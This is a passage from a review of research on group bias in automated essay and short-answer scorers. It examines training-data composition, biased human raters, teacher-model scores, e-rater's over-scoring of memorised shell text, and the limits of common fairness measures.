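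Data from the specific task seemed to reduce the problem. Fine-tuned BERT, with hundreds of graded answers, did much better at middle scores than the GPT models with ten examples, but that comparison changes the type of model as well as the amount of data. With the same model, GPT-4o, going from two examples to ten cut disagreements at five criteria from 3.50 to 2.40. Most of the improvement came with the first few extra examples, since GPT-4o's overall results with six, eight and ten were similar. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best prompted model on the smoking question but by far the worst on the anaemia question, averaging 3.86 disagreements. The ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere, because the test covered only two questions and used prompts that earlier researchers had written for GPT-4o.

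The researchers suggest letting the machine score answers it places near the top or bottom and sending the rest to a person. The human scores could then be used to fine-tune a better model.

### When the raters are biased

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) warns against treating human scores as a gold standard because bias can enter the scoring process. Johnson and McCaffrey consider it essential to check whether the human raters are fair before applying their own tests to a machine.

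Suppose groups A and B both deserve an average score of 1.0, but raters take off 0.3 points for B's style. A scorer that fully learns this penalty gives B an average of 0.7, in perfect agreement with the raters.

Scarcity can partly protect B from such raters, because a regression that penalises large weights learns an unfair deduction for a small group as incompletely as it learns a fair correction. The earlier formula, with the same penalty strength (0.05), gives these results:

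| B's share of the sample | B's average machine score | Error against the raters | Error against true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.73 | +0.03 | −0.27 |

Adding responses from B brings the scorer's scores closer to the raters' scores but makes them less fair. The scorer trained on the least data from B appears to over-score B by 0.25 points, but its scores are the closest to those B deserves. A developer who sees over-scoring should therefore consider whether the human scores are too low before correcting the scorer.

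Detecting biased raters requires evidence from outside their scores. In *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners*, Wilson and Huang (2024) used two other writing tests, one designed for English learners and a state test for all students. They studied scores from MI Write, a program that schools use to assess writing, for 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5. For English learners, MI Write's scores predicted results on both tests about as well as human scores did. But for these students, both kinds of score were less closely related to state test results than they were for other students. The researchers conclude that MI Write reproduced the biases of human scoring and was not uniquely biased.

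The relationship could be weaker for English learners even if the raters were completely fair. If English learners' true writing skills were more alike, random error would make up more of the variation in their scores. Suppose that the true scores have a variance of 1.0 among other students and 0.5 among English learners, and that random error adds 0.3 in both groups. Error would then weaken the estimated relationship by 23% for other students and 38% for English learners. The state test might also measure English learners' writing less well, which would weaken the relationship too.

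A strong relationship wouldn't prove fairness either. If raters took 0.3 points off every English learner's essay, those students' scores would still track the state test just as closely. To detect a constant penalty, researchers need to compare the groups' average scores among students with similar results on an outside test, as Kwako and colleagues did for the speaking test. The outside test also has to be fair.

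Human and machine scores can differ even when they predict another test equally well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that both a traditional scorer and prompted language models differed from human raters on English learners' essays. The traditional scorer's gaps were larger overall, while the language models' were subtler. A scorer can therefore make errors of its own in addition to reproducing its raters' biases.

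Disagreement between raters can also hint at whether a gap comes from the human scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied the three measures of Loukina and colleagues to scorers of French exam essays and found no bias by language, gender or task overall. A small language effect appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly, where language explained up to 20% of the variation in errors. It did not appear in a separate collection of essays. A gap found only where raters agree weakly may come from the human scores, but those essays might also be harder for the machine to score.

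### Training on another model's scores

Developers can also train a scorer on another model's scores, which are another possible source of bias. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, did this to reduce the cost of human scoring. They used nearly 26,000 essays from the same public collection of persuasive writing that Kwako and Ormerod studied. They fine-tuned a large "teacher" model, Llama 3.1, on 10% of the 15,594 training essays and had it score the other 90%. They then trained much smaller "student" models on the combined human and machine scores.

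The method worked well by the usual measure, QWK. ELECTRA, the smallest student model, reached only 0.658 when trained on the 10% alone. Adding the teacher's scores raised this to 0.809, almost the same as the 0.813 it reached with human scores for every essay.

The teacher also carried the group gaps into the new training data. The table shows the differences in average score on a 1-to-6 scale.

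| Comparison | All human scores | 10% human, 90% teacher | 20% human, 80% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers − English learners | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Students without − with disabilities | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Other students − economically disadvantaged | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| White − Black | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The averages do not clearly support North and Ormerod's claim that the teacher was harsher on groups that have historically received lower grades. With 10% human scores, English learners' average rose slightly, from 2.72 to 2.75, while native speakers' fell from 3.40 to 3.33. With 20%, all four gaps were close to those in the human scores or slightly wider. The teacher mostly reproduced the existing gaps, and we cannot tell from the averages whether those gaps reflect real differences in writing or biased raters.

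The teacher model marked the essays more harshly overall. It gave fewer of the top two scores when it was trained on less human data, which North and Ormerod attribute to a tendency to normalise its predictions. But it also gave more twos and slightly more ones, so its scores shifted downwards generally rather than towards the middle.

The researchers measured group bias in the training data but not in the student models' scores, so it is less clear whether the student models showed the same bias. Although the teacher was too strict, ModernBERT, the larger student model, over-scored the test essays by 0.165 standard deviations after training on data with 90% teacher scores. Gaps between groups may also change when a student model learns from the teacher's scores.

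This kind of training data can also make a group look better represented than it is. The full training set contains 1,330 essays by English learners, but a random 10% would include only about 133 of them. The teacher model would learn from those 133 and then score the other 1,197. If 133 essays are too few for the teacher to learn how English learners express good arguments, its scores for the rest cannot add that information.

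### Telling the causes apart

The most useful evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. If a group's scores are wrong because the training data has too few of its responses, adding more should reduce the error at each human score level, provided the human scores are fair. If the cause is drift, adding a random sample of the group's responses should make little difference because it leaves the group's mix of scores the same. Changing that mix should have a larger effect.

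Several causes can act at once and partly cancel each other out, so each test should measure the error at every score level as well as the group's average error.

| Cause | Expected direction of error | Effect of more minority data | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce responses | Usually too low for good answers in unfamiliar wording, but too high if that wording resembles a sign of quality | Reduces the error, especially if the new responses fill gaps at particular score levels | Add responses from the group, keep the rest of the sample fixed, and compare errors at the same human score |
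| Drift, when the scorer cannot tell the groups apart | Towards scores that are common overall, which usually narrows the gap between groups | Little change if the group's mix of scores stays the same | Give both groups the same mix of human scores in the test set and see whether the difference disappears |
| Drift, when wording reveals the group | Towards the group's own common scores, so a low-scoring group's best answers score too low | Little change from a random sample, but high-scoring responses should help | Retrain with the same mix of human scores in both groups |
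| Biased raters | None against the same raters if the scorer copies them fully, but too low or too high against true quality | No improvement, and possibly a closer copy of the bias | Compare groups with similar results on a fair outside test, or have raters score the same content in different wording |
| Biased scores from another model | May follow the other model's errors | No improvement if the same model scores the new responses | Compare both models with fair human scores for each group |

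## Experiments that change who is in the training data

If an automated scorer misjudges a group because it was trained on too few of the group's responses, changing that number should change its errors on that group. Several teams have tested this by training the same kind of model on responses from different mixes of students, then comparing how the versions score the same test responses. The questions and human raters stay the same, so they can't explain differences between the versions.

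### Scorers trained with and without English learners

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the California problem. For each of 21 questions from the state's science test, they fine-tuned four versions of BERT. They trained one only on English learners' responses, another only on other students' responses, a third on the natural mix, and a fourth on equal numbers from both groups. The four training samples for a question were the same size, so no version had the advantage of more data.

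The questions came in three sets, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 responses by English learners. The whole training sample could be no larger than that number. For the questions with 200, a training sample of 200 responses with the natural mix of students would include only about 25 by English learners, compared with 100 in a balanced sample.

The table shows the median accuracy for each set of questions, and the median gap between other students' average score and English learners' average score. Scores run from 0 to 2.

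| Training sample | Accuracy, 30,000 set | Accuracy, 1,000 set | Accuracy, 200 set | Gap, 30,000 set | Gap, 1,000 set | Gap, 200 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | – | – | – | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Natural mix | 93.1% | 81.9% | 76.1% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Balanced mix | 92.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| English learners only | 92.0% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
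| Other students only | 93.0% | 81.9% | 74.3% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

If scarcity leads to under-scoring, the version trained without any English learners' responses should widen the gap. It did with the most data, but only by about 0.01 points. With the least data, its gap was narrower than the gap in human scores. The version trained on the natural mix also stayed close to the human gap in all three sets.

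The two versions with extra English learners had narrower gaps than the other two in every set. In the smallest set, the gap fell to 0.37 with the balanced mix and to 0.14 with English learners only. But the version trained only on English learners was wrong on almost half of all responses. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as happens when a scorer gives every student the same score. A sample of 200 English learner responses typically includes fewer than ten that earned a 2, the top score, so this version had few top answers to learn from. Students who write top answers, most of whom are not English learners, would have lost the most points.

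The balanced mix is harder to interpret because it was as accurate as the natural mix. It may have narrowed the gap by helping the scorer recognise good answers in English learners' wording. It may instead have made the scorer stricter with everyone, since English learners' responses have lower scores on average and adding them makes low scores more common in the training sample. A stricter scorer narrows the gap because other students have more points to lose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the narrower gap means less bias against English learners or lower scores for everyone else. Reporting each group's average error separately would help settle this.

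### How a real effect could have gone unnoticed

Guo and colleagues conclude that their results should ease unnecessary fears of bias. They argue that short science answers depend less on language skill than essays do, and that diagrams and tables in science questions can help students who struggle with English. They may be right, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest effect.

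To compare the gaps, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each question as a single observation no matter how many students answered it. The test ranks the differences between machine and human gaps by size, then checks whether the differences in one direction outweigh those in the other. Even if the differences on all n questions go the same way, the p-value cannot fall below a fixed limit:

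smallest possible p-value = 1 ÷ 2^(n − 1)

With five questions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so no version could have differed significantly from the human raters in the 1,000 set. The p-value of 0.188 for the natural mix in that set implies that the machine gap was wider than the human gap on four of the five questions. That could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that the gap stayed the same.

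The formula also resolves a contradiction in the paper. According to the abstract, the largest set has ten questions and the smallest has six, but the main text reverses these numbers. The main text must be right, because one p-value for the smallest set is 0.002, and the lowest possible p-value with six questions is 0.031. With ten questions the lowest is 0.002, so the version trained only on English learners must have narrowed the gap on all ten.

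Overall accuracy is an even weaker test of harm to English learners, because they wrote only about 12% of the responses to the smallest questions. Leaving them out of the training sample lowered median accuracy from 76.1% to 74.3%, which was not a significant change. If the whole drop came from English learners' responses, accuracy on those responses would have fallen by about 16 points, but this can't be checked from the published figures. The two versions trained on a single group are also hard to compare, because the one trained only on English learners was tested mostly on other students' responses (about 88%), while only 12% of the responses used to test the other version came from English learners.

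An average gap can also hide errors on the few English learner answers that deserve a 2. Wang and colleagues looked at these errors directly in their follow-up on the same California data.

### Why 1,000 responses is not a safe minimum

The abstract reports no bias with about 1,000 or more English learner responses and possible concerns with about 200. The experiment does not support a general rule that 1,000 responses from a group are enough, partly because the set with about 1,000 English learner responses had only five questions.

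Accuracy fell from about 93% in the largest set to 76% in the smallest, but the sets also contained different questions, and those in the smallest may have been harder. Training on 200 responses to questions from the largest set would have isolated the effect of sample size.

None of the natural samples in the middle set contained 1,000 English learners. English learners made up around 9% of the students who answered those questions, so a natural sample of 1,000 would include about 90 of them. The version trained only on other students' answers had none, and its gap was still close to the gap in human scores. If the result is reassuring, it suggests that English learners' answers to those five questions were similar enough to other students' answers for the scorer to handle them, but it does not show how many English learner responses a scorer needs to be safe.

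Other research shows that the number of training examples needed depends on the task and the model. In the hair-colour experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 1,387 training pictures of blond men were too few, and the network classified only 41% of new ones correctly. For short answers, *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach* (Zhang, Johnson and Ruan, 2024) compares its BERT scorers with scorers from an older study that counted short word sequences. The older scorers reached a QWK of 0.7 on about half the questions, and needed at least 800 training responses to do so. BERT reached 0.75 on 11 of 13 questions, even when trained on only about 560 responses.

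### Giving every group an equal share

In the one-feature regression described earlier, balancing the sample halved the smaller group's error but made the larger group's much worse. The closest real example is a study of e-rater, an essay scorer from the testing organisation ETS that uses hand-designed features. *The Impact of Sampling Approach on Population Invariance in Automated Scoring* (Zhang, 2013) compared ways of choosing GRE essays to set e-rater's weights. The aim was population invariance, meaning that scores work in the same way for every group. Samples with equal numbers from each language group came closest to this, whether Zhang compared the groups on agreement with human raters or on how the scores correlated with other information about the test-takers.

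The best sampling method depended on the aim in Zhang's 2012 dissertation, *Sampling Issues and Error Control in Calibrating Automated Scoring Models for Essays*, which compared three general types of sampling at five sample sizes. Samples that matched the population's mix of countries, or its mix of countries and languages, were the most effective for setting the model's weights. Samples with equal numbers from each language group worked best for consistency between groups, but Zhang preferred proportional sampling by country for both aims together. Zhang also names three other possible causes of inconsistent scores, which could interact with the choice of sample: raters who treat groups differently, large differences in writing skill, and the limits of a linear model.

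Zhang and colleagues studied the issue again with BERT, using 13 questions from a state science test with answers of about 20 to 40 words. For each question, they compared a random sample of about 1,000 responses with a sample of about 560 split equally among White students, Hispanic students, Asian students and all other students combined. Because Asian students made up about 10% of the population and Hispanic students about 50%, the equal sample had more responses from Asian students than the random one (140 compared with about 100) but far fewer from Hispanic students (140 compared with about 500).

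Overall, training on equal shares of each group made fairness neither better nor worse. The researchers used the correction for rater error described earlier to estimate how far machine scores for each group differed from human scores among students with the same true score. Most differences were under 0.1 points on the two-point scale, and all were under 0.2. The differences for Hispanic students stayed within these limits even though the equal sample had over two-thirds fewer of their responses.

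The clearest exception was a question on which all the scorers gave Asian students too little credit. One version with equal shares noticeably reduced this error and also did better for Asian students on another question. But Asian students had the highest average human score on all 13 questions, so giving them a larger share also put more high-scoring answers into the training sample, and either change could have helped. As a next step, Zhang and colleagues suggest selecting equal numbers from each group at each score level, which would separate the two effects.

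They also trained a second version with equal shares, which differed mainly in its validation set, the responses used to monitor training. The first version's validation set had over 900 responses in a mix quite unlike the population, while the second's had only about 120 to 180, chosen to match the population. The smaller size seemed to cause more error than the mismatch, since the second version's overall average was too high by at least 0.15 standard deviations on four questions. An experiment that varies the training mix can therefore give misleading results if the validation set changes too.

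The e-rater and BERT results fit the theory that a group's share of the training data matters more when a model is too simple to handle different ways of writing. But the experiments also differed in response length and in the groups they compared, so they do not isolate the effect of the model.

### Training on boys or girls alone

A more extreme test is to leave a group out completely. In *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023) did this by fine-tuning BERT and GPT-3.5 on answers from boys only, girls only, or both. The answers came from six high-school science tasks. In one task, students explained whether a falling weight that turns a paddle wheel would warm the water around it.

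Human raters gave girls 0.096 points more than boys on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows each scorer's gap between girls and boys. It also shows equalised odds, a measure of how much a scorer's errors differ between two groups. This is the larger of two differences between boys and girls, in the true-positive rate and in the false-positive rate, so 0 means both rates are equal.

| Training sample | BERT gap | GPT-3.5 gap | BERT equalised odds | GPT-3.5 equalised odds |
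|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Boys only | 0.074 | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Girls only | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

The abstract reports that training on one gender widened the gap compared with human scores. The averages show this for only one of the four single-gender scorers, GPT-3.5 trained on boys. The other three narrowed the gap, while both mixed-gender scorers widened it slightly. The reported significance tests can't resolve this discrepancy, because the differences given in the text don't match the averages. For BERT trained on boys, for example, the averages imply a difference of 0.022 from the human gap, but the text gives 0.034.

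Both models had better equalised odds when trained on responses from boys and girls together. But the mixed samples had 909 to 1,148 responses per task, compared with 342 to 364 in the boys-only samples and 448 to 478 in the girls-only samples. A scorer trained on two or three times as much data should make fewer errors, which limits how much the errors can differ between groups. Testing the effect of the mix itself would have required a mixed sample as small as the single-gender ones.

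### Training on one ability group

Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, included the control that the gender experiment lacked. They used 4,589 essays on energy and cars by 1,839 students at German secondary schools, who had also taken a nonverbal reasoning test made up of shapes. The scorers detected which of five elements of an argument each essay contained, such as an introduction or a warrant (an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim), so that software could give students feedback rather than grades.

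The researchers trained some scorers on essays by students in the top quarter of the reasoning test, others on essays by students in the bottom quarter, and a third set on a sample of similar size from all four quarters. Each sample could have had at most about 920 essays. The table shows agreement (kappa) with human annotators on the full test set for BERT and for a simpler model that counts words and short phrases.

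| Element | All training data | Mixed quarter | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction (BERT) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Conclusion (BERT) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Main claim (BERT) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Position (BERT) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Warrant (BERT) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average of five (BERT) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
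| Average of five (simpler model) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Most of the loss came from having less data. Cutting the sample to a quarter while keeping its mix of abilities lowered BERT's average kappa by about 0.12. Restricting that smaller sample to one ability group lowered the average by only another 0.03 to 0.04. The simpler model did slightly better with the lowest-ability quarter than with the mixed sample.

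The averages hide differences between elements. For introductions, the simpler model worked best on students like those it was trained on, whether from the top or bottom quarter, and the mixed sample gave the most even results. For main claims, performance was similar for every combination of training sample and test group. The reason may be that stronger and weaker students open their essays differently but state their main claims in much the same way.

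Ability is also probably more closely tied to the quality of a student's argument than first language or gender is. Top students probably write more complete arguments, and in a different style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of a change in how common each element is.

### How a study can report both no bias and harm

The abstract of the German study reports "no bias but very low accuracy" for students outside the training sample, but the paper later says that training on a single group seems to introduce a bias that disadvantages others. These statements are compatible because they rely on different measures. The first is based on the three measures of Loukina and colleagues, all of which stayed below 0.1, and the second is based on kappa, calculated separately for students in each quarter.

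Schaller and colleagues took the limit of 0.1 from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who proposed it for standardised mean differences. The three measures are proportions of variance explained, so 0.1 means something quite different for them. With two groups of equal size, an overall score difference of 0.1 would mean that the groups' average errors were about 0.63 standard deviations apart, so the limit would allow much larger differences than it was meant to.

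The problem is just as serious for the measure of accuracy. Suppose that a scorer trained on one quarter of the students is wrong on 10% of their essays and 30% of everyone else's. Group membership would explain only 4% of the variation in squared errors, so the index would be 0.04 and the scorer would pass. The index would not reach 0.1 until the error rate for the other students was about 45%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no decision.

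The signed measures can miss the problem completely, because elements that the scorer overlooks and elements that it wrongly detects cancel out.

A model can do well on these fairness measures without being useful. The simpler model, trained on the top quarter, had a kappa of 0.02 for detecting a student's position, barely better than chance, yet none of its fairness values was above 0.036. Its mistakes apparently all went in the same direction, as they would if it gave nearly every essay the same answer.

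The gender study has the opposite problem, because Latif and colleagues set the limit for equalised odds at 0.01, which was so strict that every scorer failed. Each task had only about 90 boys and 115 girls in the test set. If half of each group's answers count as positive and a scorer that ignores gender correctly identifies 80% of them, the difference between the rates for boys and girls has a standard error of about 0.08. Even with all six tasks combined, it would be about 0.03. A fair scorer would therefore usually exceed the limit by chance. Chance could also explain the differences between the training samples in the earlier table.

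### Changing the topic or the standard of comparison

Developers sometimes need to score answers to a new essay question before they have any graded examples. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, studied this with 20,626 essays from the public collection of persuasive writing described earlier. They trained five kinds of scorer on essays about the same topic as the test essays, and four different kinds on essays about the other 11 topics. Scoring was less accurate on unfamiliar topics, where the best scorer reached an average QWK of 0.744, compared with 0.811 for the best topic-specific scorer.

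Yang and colleagues also found that topic-specific scorers were more often biased by students' economic status, but much of this result came from one of the five, a neural network called SKIPFLOW-LSTM. The table shows the average number of topics, out of 12, on which a scorer had a statistically significant difference between economically disadvantaged students and others.

| Scorers | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
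|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-specific, all five | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Topic-specific, without SKIPFLOW-LSTM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Trained on other topics | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Without that network, the topic-specific scorers look fairer on two of the three measures. They still look less fair on the conditional measure. Rater error could be part of the reason, as in the speech study, because disadvantaged students' essays have lower human scores on average.

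The two settings also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. The closest comparison is between two support vector machines, a traditional type of classifier. The first used every feature and trained on the topic it scored, while the second used only features that matter on any topic and trained on the other topics. The first had significant differences on two topics and the second on one, all in the overall score difference. Their average QWKs were 0.733 for the first and 0.744 for the second.

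Leaving out a topic can also change which students are in the training sample. In the later GPT-4o study, which covered six topics from this collection, about two-thirds of the non-native speakers' essays were about distance learning. A scorer trained on the other five topics would have few essays by non-native speakers in its training data. The 2024 tables cover economic status, so they do not show whether non-native speakers' scores suffered.

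Experiments that compare training samples also need a standard that does not favour one group. Arthurs and Alvero (2020) examined this problem in *Whose Truth Is the Ground Truth*, using college admissions essays. They studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from the contexts in which the words appear. They found that the usual tests of word vectors favour the language of students from high-income families. Vectors learned from poorer students' essays can do worse on those tests simply because the tests count richer students' usage as correct. The paper's main finding is about how researchers evaluate word vectors, although Schaller and colleagues cite it as evidence about essay scorers. In automated scoring, human scores play the same role as those tests. If raters prefer one group's wording, a scorer trained on that group may seem better than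 it is.

The table compares the scoring experiments. In the experiments on English learners and on racial and ethnic groups, giving one group a larger share of the training data meant using fewer responses from others. The gender study avoided this trade-off only because its mixed samples were larger overall.

| Study | What changed in training | Groups compared | Smallest training sample | Result |
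|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Four mixes of equal size | English learners and other students | About 200 responses, of which about 25 by English learners in the natural mix | Leaving out English learners did not significantly widen the gap, while adding them narrowed it in the smallest samples |
| Zhang | Ways of sampling GRE essays for e-rater | Language groups | Five sizes compared in the related dissertation | Equal numbers by language gave the most consistent scoring |
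| Zhang and colleagues | Random sample or equal shares | Racial and ethnic groups | 484 responses | No general change in fairness, but smaller errors for Asian students on two questions |
| Latif and colleagues | Boys, girls or both | Boys and girls | 342 responses | Three of four single-gender scorers narrowed the gap, and mixed samples were larger |
| Schaller and colleagues | Top quarter, bottom quarter or mixed | Reasoning ability | At most about 920 essays | Often less accurate outside the trained group, with most of the overall loss due to less data |
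| Yang and colleagues | Same topic or other topics | Economically disadvantaged students and others | About 1,400 essays per topic on average | Lower accuracy on new topics, with no clear effect on fairness |

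## Group differences in scorers trained on ordinary samples

Most evidence about group differences comes from studies that compare a finished scorer's scores with human scores, group by group. The researchers did not vary the training sample, so they could not isolate the causes of the gaps they found. A group that is scarce in the sample may also differ from others in writing skill, essay length or test preparation, and human raters may treat it differently.

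Three kinds of evidence could connect a gap to training data. The first is *known composition*, which means researchers know how much of the training data each group wrote. The second is a *retrained comparison*, the kind of experiment described in the previous section. The third is a *dose-response pattern*, a trend across many groups in which errors are larger for groups that wrote less of the training data. Only one of the studies below, on essays by writers with 11 first languages, looks for such a trend.

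### Early results for e-rater

ETS's essay scorer, e-rater, has the longest record. Burstein and Chodorow (1999), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, tested an early version on two questions from the Test of Written English. They trained it on 255 essays per question, 75% of them by nonnative speakers, so nonnative writing as a whole was not scarce. The table combines the results for both questions, on a scale from 1 to 6.

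| Native language | Test essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 297 | 3.84 | 3.69 | −0.15 |
| Chinese | 292 | 4.01 | 4.08 | +0.07 |
| Spanish | 269 | 4.02 | 3.69 | −0.32 |
| English, born in the US | 200 | 4.89 | 4.94 | +0.05 |
| English, born elsewhere | 80 | 4.52 | 4.56 | +0.04 |

Human raters gave Chinese and Spanish speakers almost the same average score, but e-rater's averages for the two groups differed by 0.39 points. A pull towards the overall average cannot explain this gap, since it would move two groups with equal averages by about the same amount. Random rater error is an unlikely explanation for the same reason.

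A shortage of Spanish speakers' essays is still possible, because the paper does not break down the 75% by language. Such a shortage could have affected scores through the part of e-rater that compared each new essay's vocabulary with that of the training essays. This part found the six most similar training essays and averaged their human scores, giving closer matches more weight. If a group had few essays in the sample, most of the matches for its new essays would come from other groups.

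Burstein and Chodorow concluded that nonstandard English had not confused e-rater. They noted that the differences were only a fraction of a point and that agreement with human raters did not differ significantly between language groups. But they counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point. By that standard, giving every essay a 4 would have produced about 84% agreement, compared with 92% for e-rater, so the measure could easily miss a shift of a third of a point.

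Essay length may also have played a part. ETS had deliberately left direct measures of length out of e-rater, but other features can rise with length. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) examined this on TOEFL essays. According to *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012), it found that a newer version of e-rater relied less on length, but that its other measures explained only 14% of the variance in human scores once length was removed. A scorer that relies this much on length favours groups that write more, whatever their share of the training sample.

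### Why e-rater over-scored essays from China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE, the US graduate admissions test, by gender, ethnicity and country. Average scores were almost identical for most groups. The notable exception was mainland China, whose essays e-rater scored much higher than people did. Essays from Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia did not show this difference.

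The direction of the error and the contrast with Taiwan are both evidence against a simple shortage of Chinese speakers' essays as the cause. Unfamiliar wording would more often lead to scores that are too low, and writers in Taiwan and mainland China share a language. The pattern was broader on the TOEFL, where e-rater also tended to inflate scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to an account of a 2012 study in The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Other groups may do worse with e-rater than with human raters. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, lists Arabic and Hindi speakers on the TOEFL and African Americans on the GRE among them.

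The leading explanation for the high scores is that some test-takers memorise what testers call shell text, well-structured paragraphs that suit almost any topic. Human raters notice that such an essay barely addresses the question, but a scorer that measures structure may still give it a high score. Haswell and colleagues quote the 2012 study as finding that e-rater tended to score slightly off-topic essays generously and, for certain groups, did the same with well-organised essays that had flawed grammar and usage.

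ETS followed this up in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018). In a passage reproduced in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, Ramineni and Williamson report that raters found shell text and wording copied from the question were common in essays from China. They also found that human raters and e-rater combine evidence differently. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up its features with fixed weights. Barkaoui and Woodworth, summarising the same research, note that e-rater seems less severe than human raters on language.

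Suppose a scorer averages a mark for organisation and a mark for language, each out of 6. Human raters do the same, except that they never give more than 3 to an essay with a language mark below 3. An essay with 6 for organisation and 2 for language gets a 4 from the scorer and a 3 from the raters. If such essays are rare in the training sample, they have little effect on the scorer's weights. Adding many more of them would not fully solve the problem, because no fixed pair of weights can reproduce the raters' rule. Lowering the weight on organisation would reduce this essay's score, but it would also change the scores of essays that the scorer had marked correctly.

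The memorised-text explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it by retraining e-rater with more shell essays. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater's training to simulate learning from a less able group of GRE test-takers. That experiment concerned ability, so it does not show whether the mix of countries caused the over-scoring. Ramineni and Williamson report that the GRE gap had no adverse effect on test-takers' results because ETS used e-rater only to check human scores.

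### Different scorers on the same essays

If the make-up of the training sample alone determined a scorer's biases, different models trained on the same essays should have similar biases. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage in Writing* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three types of model on essays by upper elementary students, scored for how well the students used evidence from a text they had read. One model used hand-designed features, another was a neural network, and the third was a neural network with hand-designed features added.

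Researchers used the three fairness measures of Loukina and colleagues to test scoring models trained on the same essays. The models had different biases, which between them involved gender, race and socioeconomic status. The sample may have contributed to each bias, but its effect must have depended on the model. A developer who finds one model unfair to a group could therefore train another on the same essays before paying to collect new ones.

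The racial comparison covered only African American students, because the other racial and ethnic groups were too small to analyse. Hispanic students made up 22.0% of the sample, White students 12.1% and Asian students 4.3%. African American students were therefore probably the largest group, so any bias against them is unlikely to come from having too few of them in the sample. Small numbers are more likely to cause bias against the other groups, which the comparison left out.

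The scoring method can also affect group differences. *Using automated analysis to assess middle school students' competence with scientific argumentation* compared two ways of scoring students' written arguments. One assigned a single overall score, and the other combined the results of separate models for components such as an accurate claim or sufficient evidence. The component method worked better overall, but on some questions it was biased in scoring English learners relative to other students. Better agreement with human raters therefore does not guarantee smaller differences between groups.

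### A French exam with almost no bias

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* found almost no group bias in automated scoring of the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), a high-stakes exam that people take for purposes including French citizenship and immigration to Canada. The researchers trained eight types of scorer on TCF essays, all built on a French language model related to BERT. The main collection contained 27,683 essays, and 80% of it was used for training each time.

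The small language effect described earlier came from the 791 essays on which two raters had differed by two levels, where some scorers also showed a small task effect. Across the whole collection, the scorers showed no bias by language, gender or task, and performed similarly on versions of the exam for different purposes.

The researchers then tested the scorers on 961 further essays, each scored by 9 to 55 raters, and again found no bias. This result deserves particular weight because averaging so many ratings removes most of the random error that can make a fair scorer look biased against a low-scoring group, or hide a real bias. The scorers also agreed with the averaged ratings at least as well as individual raters did.

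However, the researchers had balanced the training sample across proficiency levels and the main languages that candidates used, so it was not an ordinary sample. Someone worried about scarcity would recommend this kind of balance. We therefore know part of the sample's composition, and the result fits the idea that balance prevents bias. But without a second set of scorers trained on an unbalanced sample, we cannot tell whether the balancing made any difference.

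Two features of the analysis could have hidden some bias. First, candidates came from more than 164 language backgrounds, but the sampling had separate categories for only seven languages and grouped the rest as "other". If the analysis used the same categories, scores that were too low for speakers of one language in the "other" group could cancel out scores that were too high for speakers of another. Second, the weakest effects reported as biases explain about 10% of the variation in errors. If that was the cut-off, it was as lenient as the limit in the German study of ability groups, and a large difference between groups might not have counted as a bias.

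Group averages can also hide scoring errors for unusual individuals. One candidate typed "è" instead of "e" throughout an essay, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could easily read it, but the scorer got the essay's level badly wrong. The best scorer also seemed to rely heavily on spelling and other word-level errors. It placed some essays at A1, the lowest level, when human raters had placed them two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. This could harm a group whose members spell poorly but write fluently, although the study found no sign of such harm to any language group.

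### GPT-4o and Asian American students

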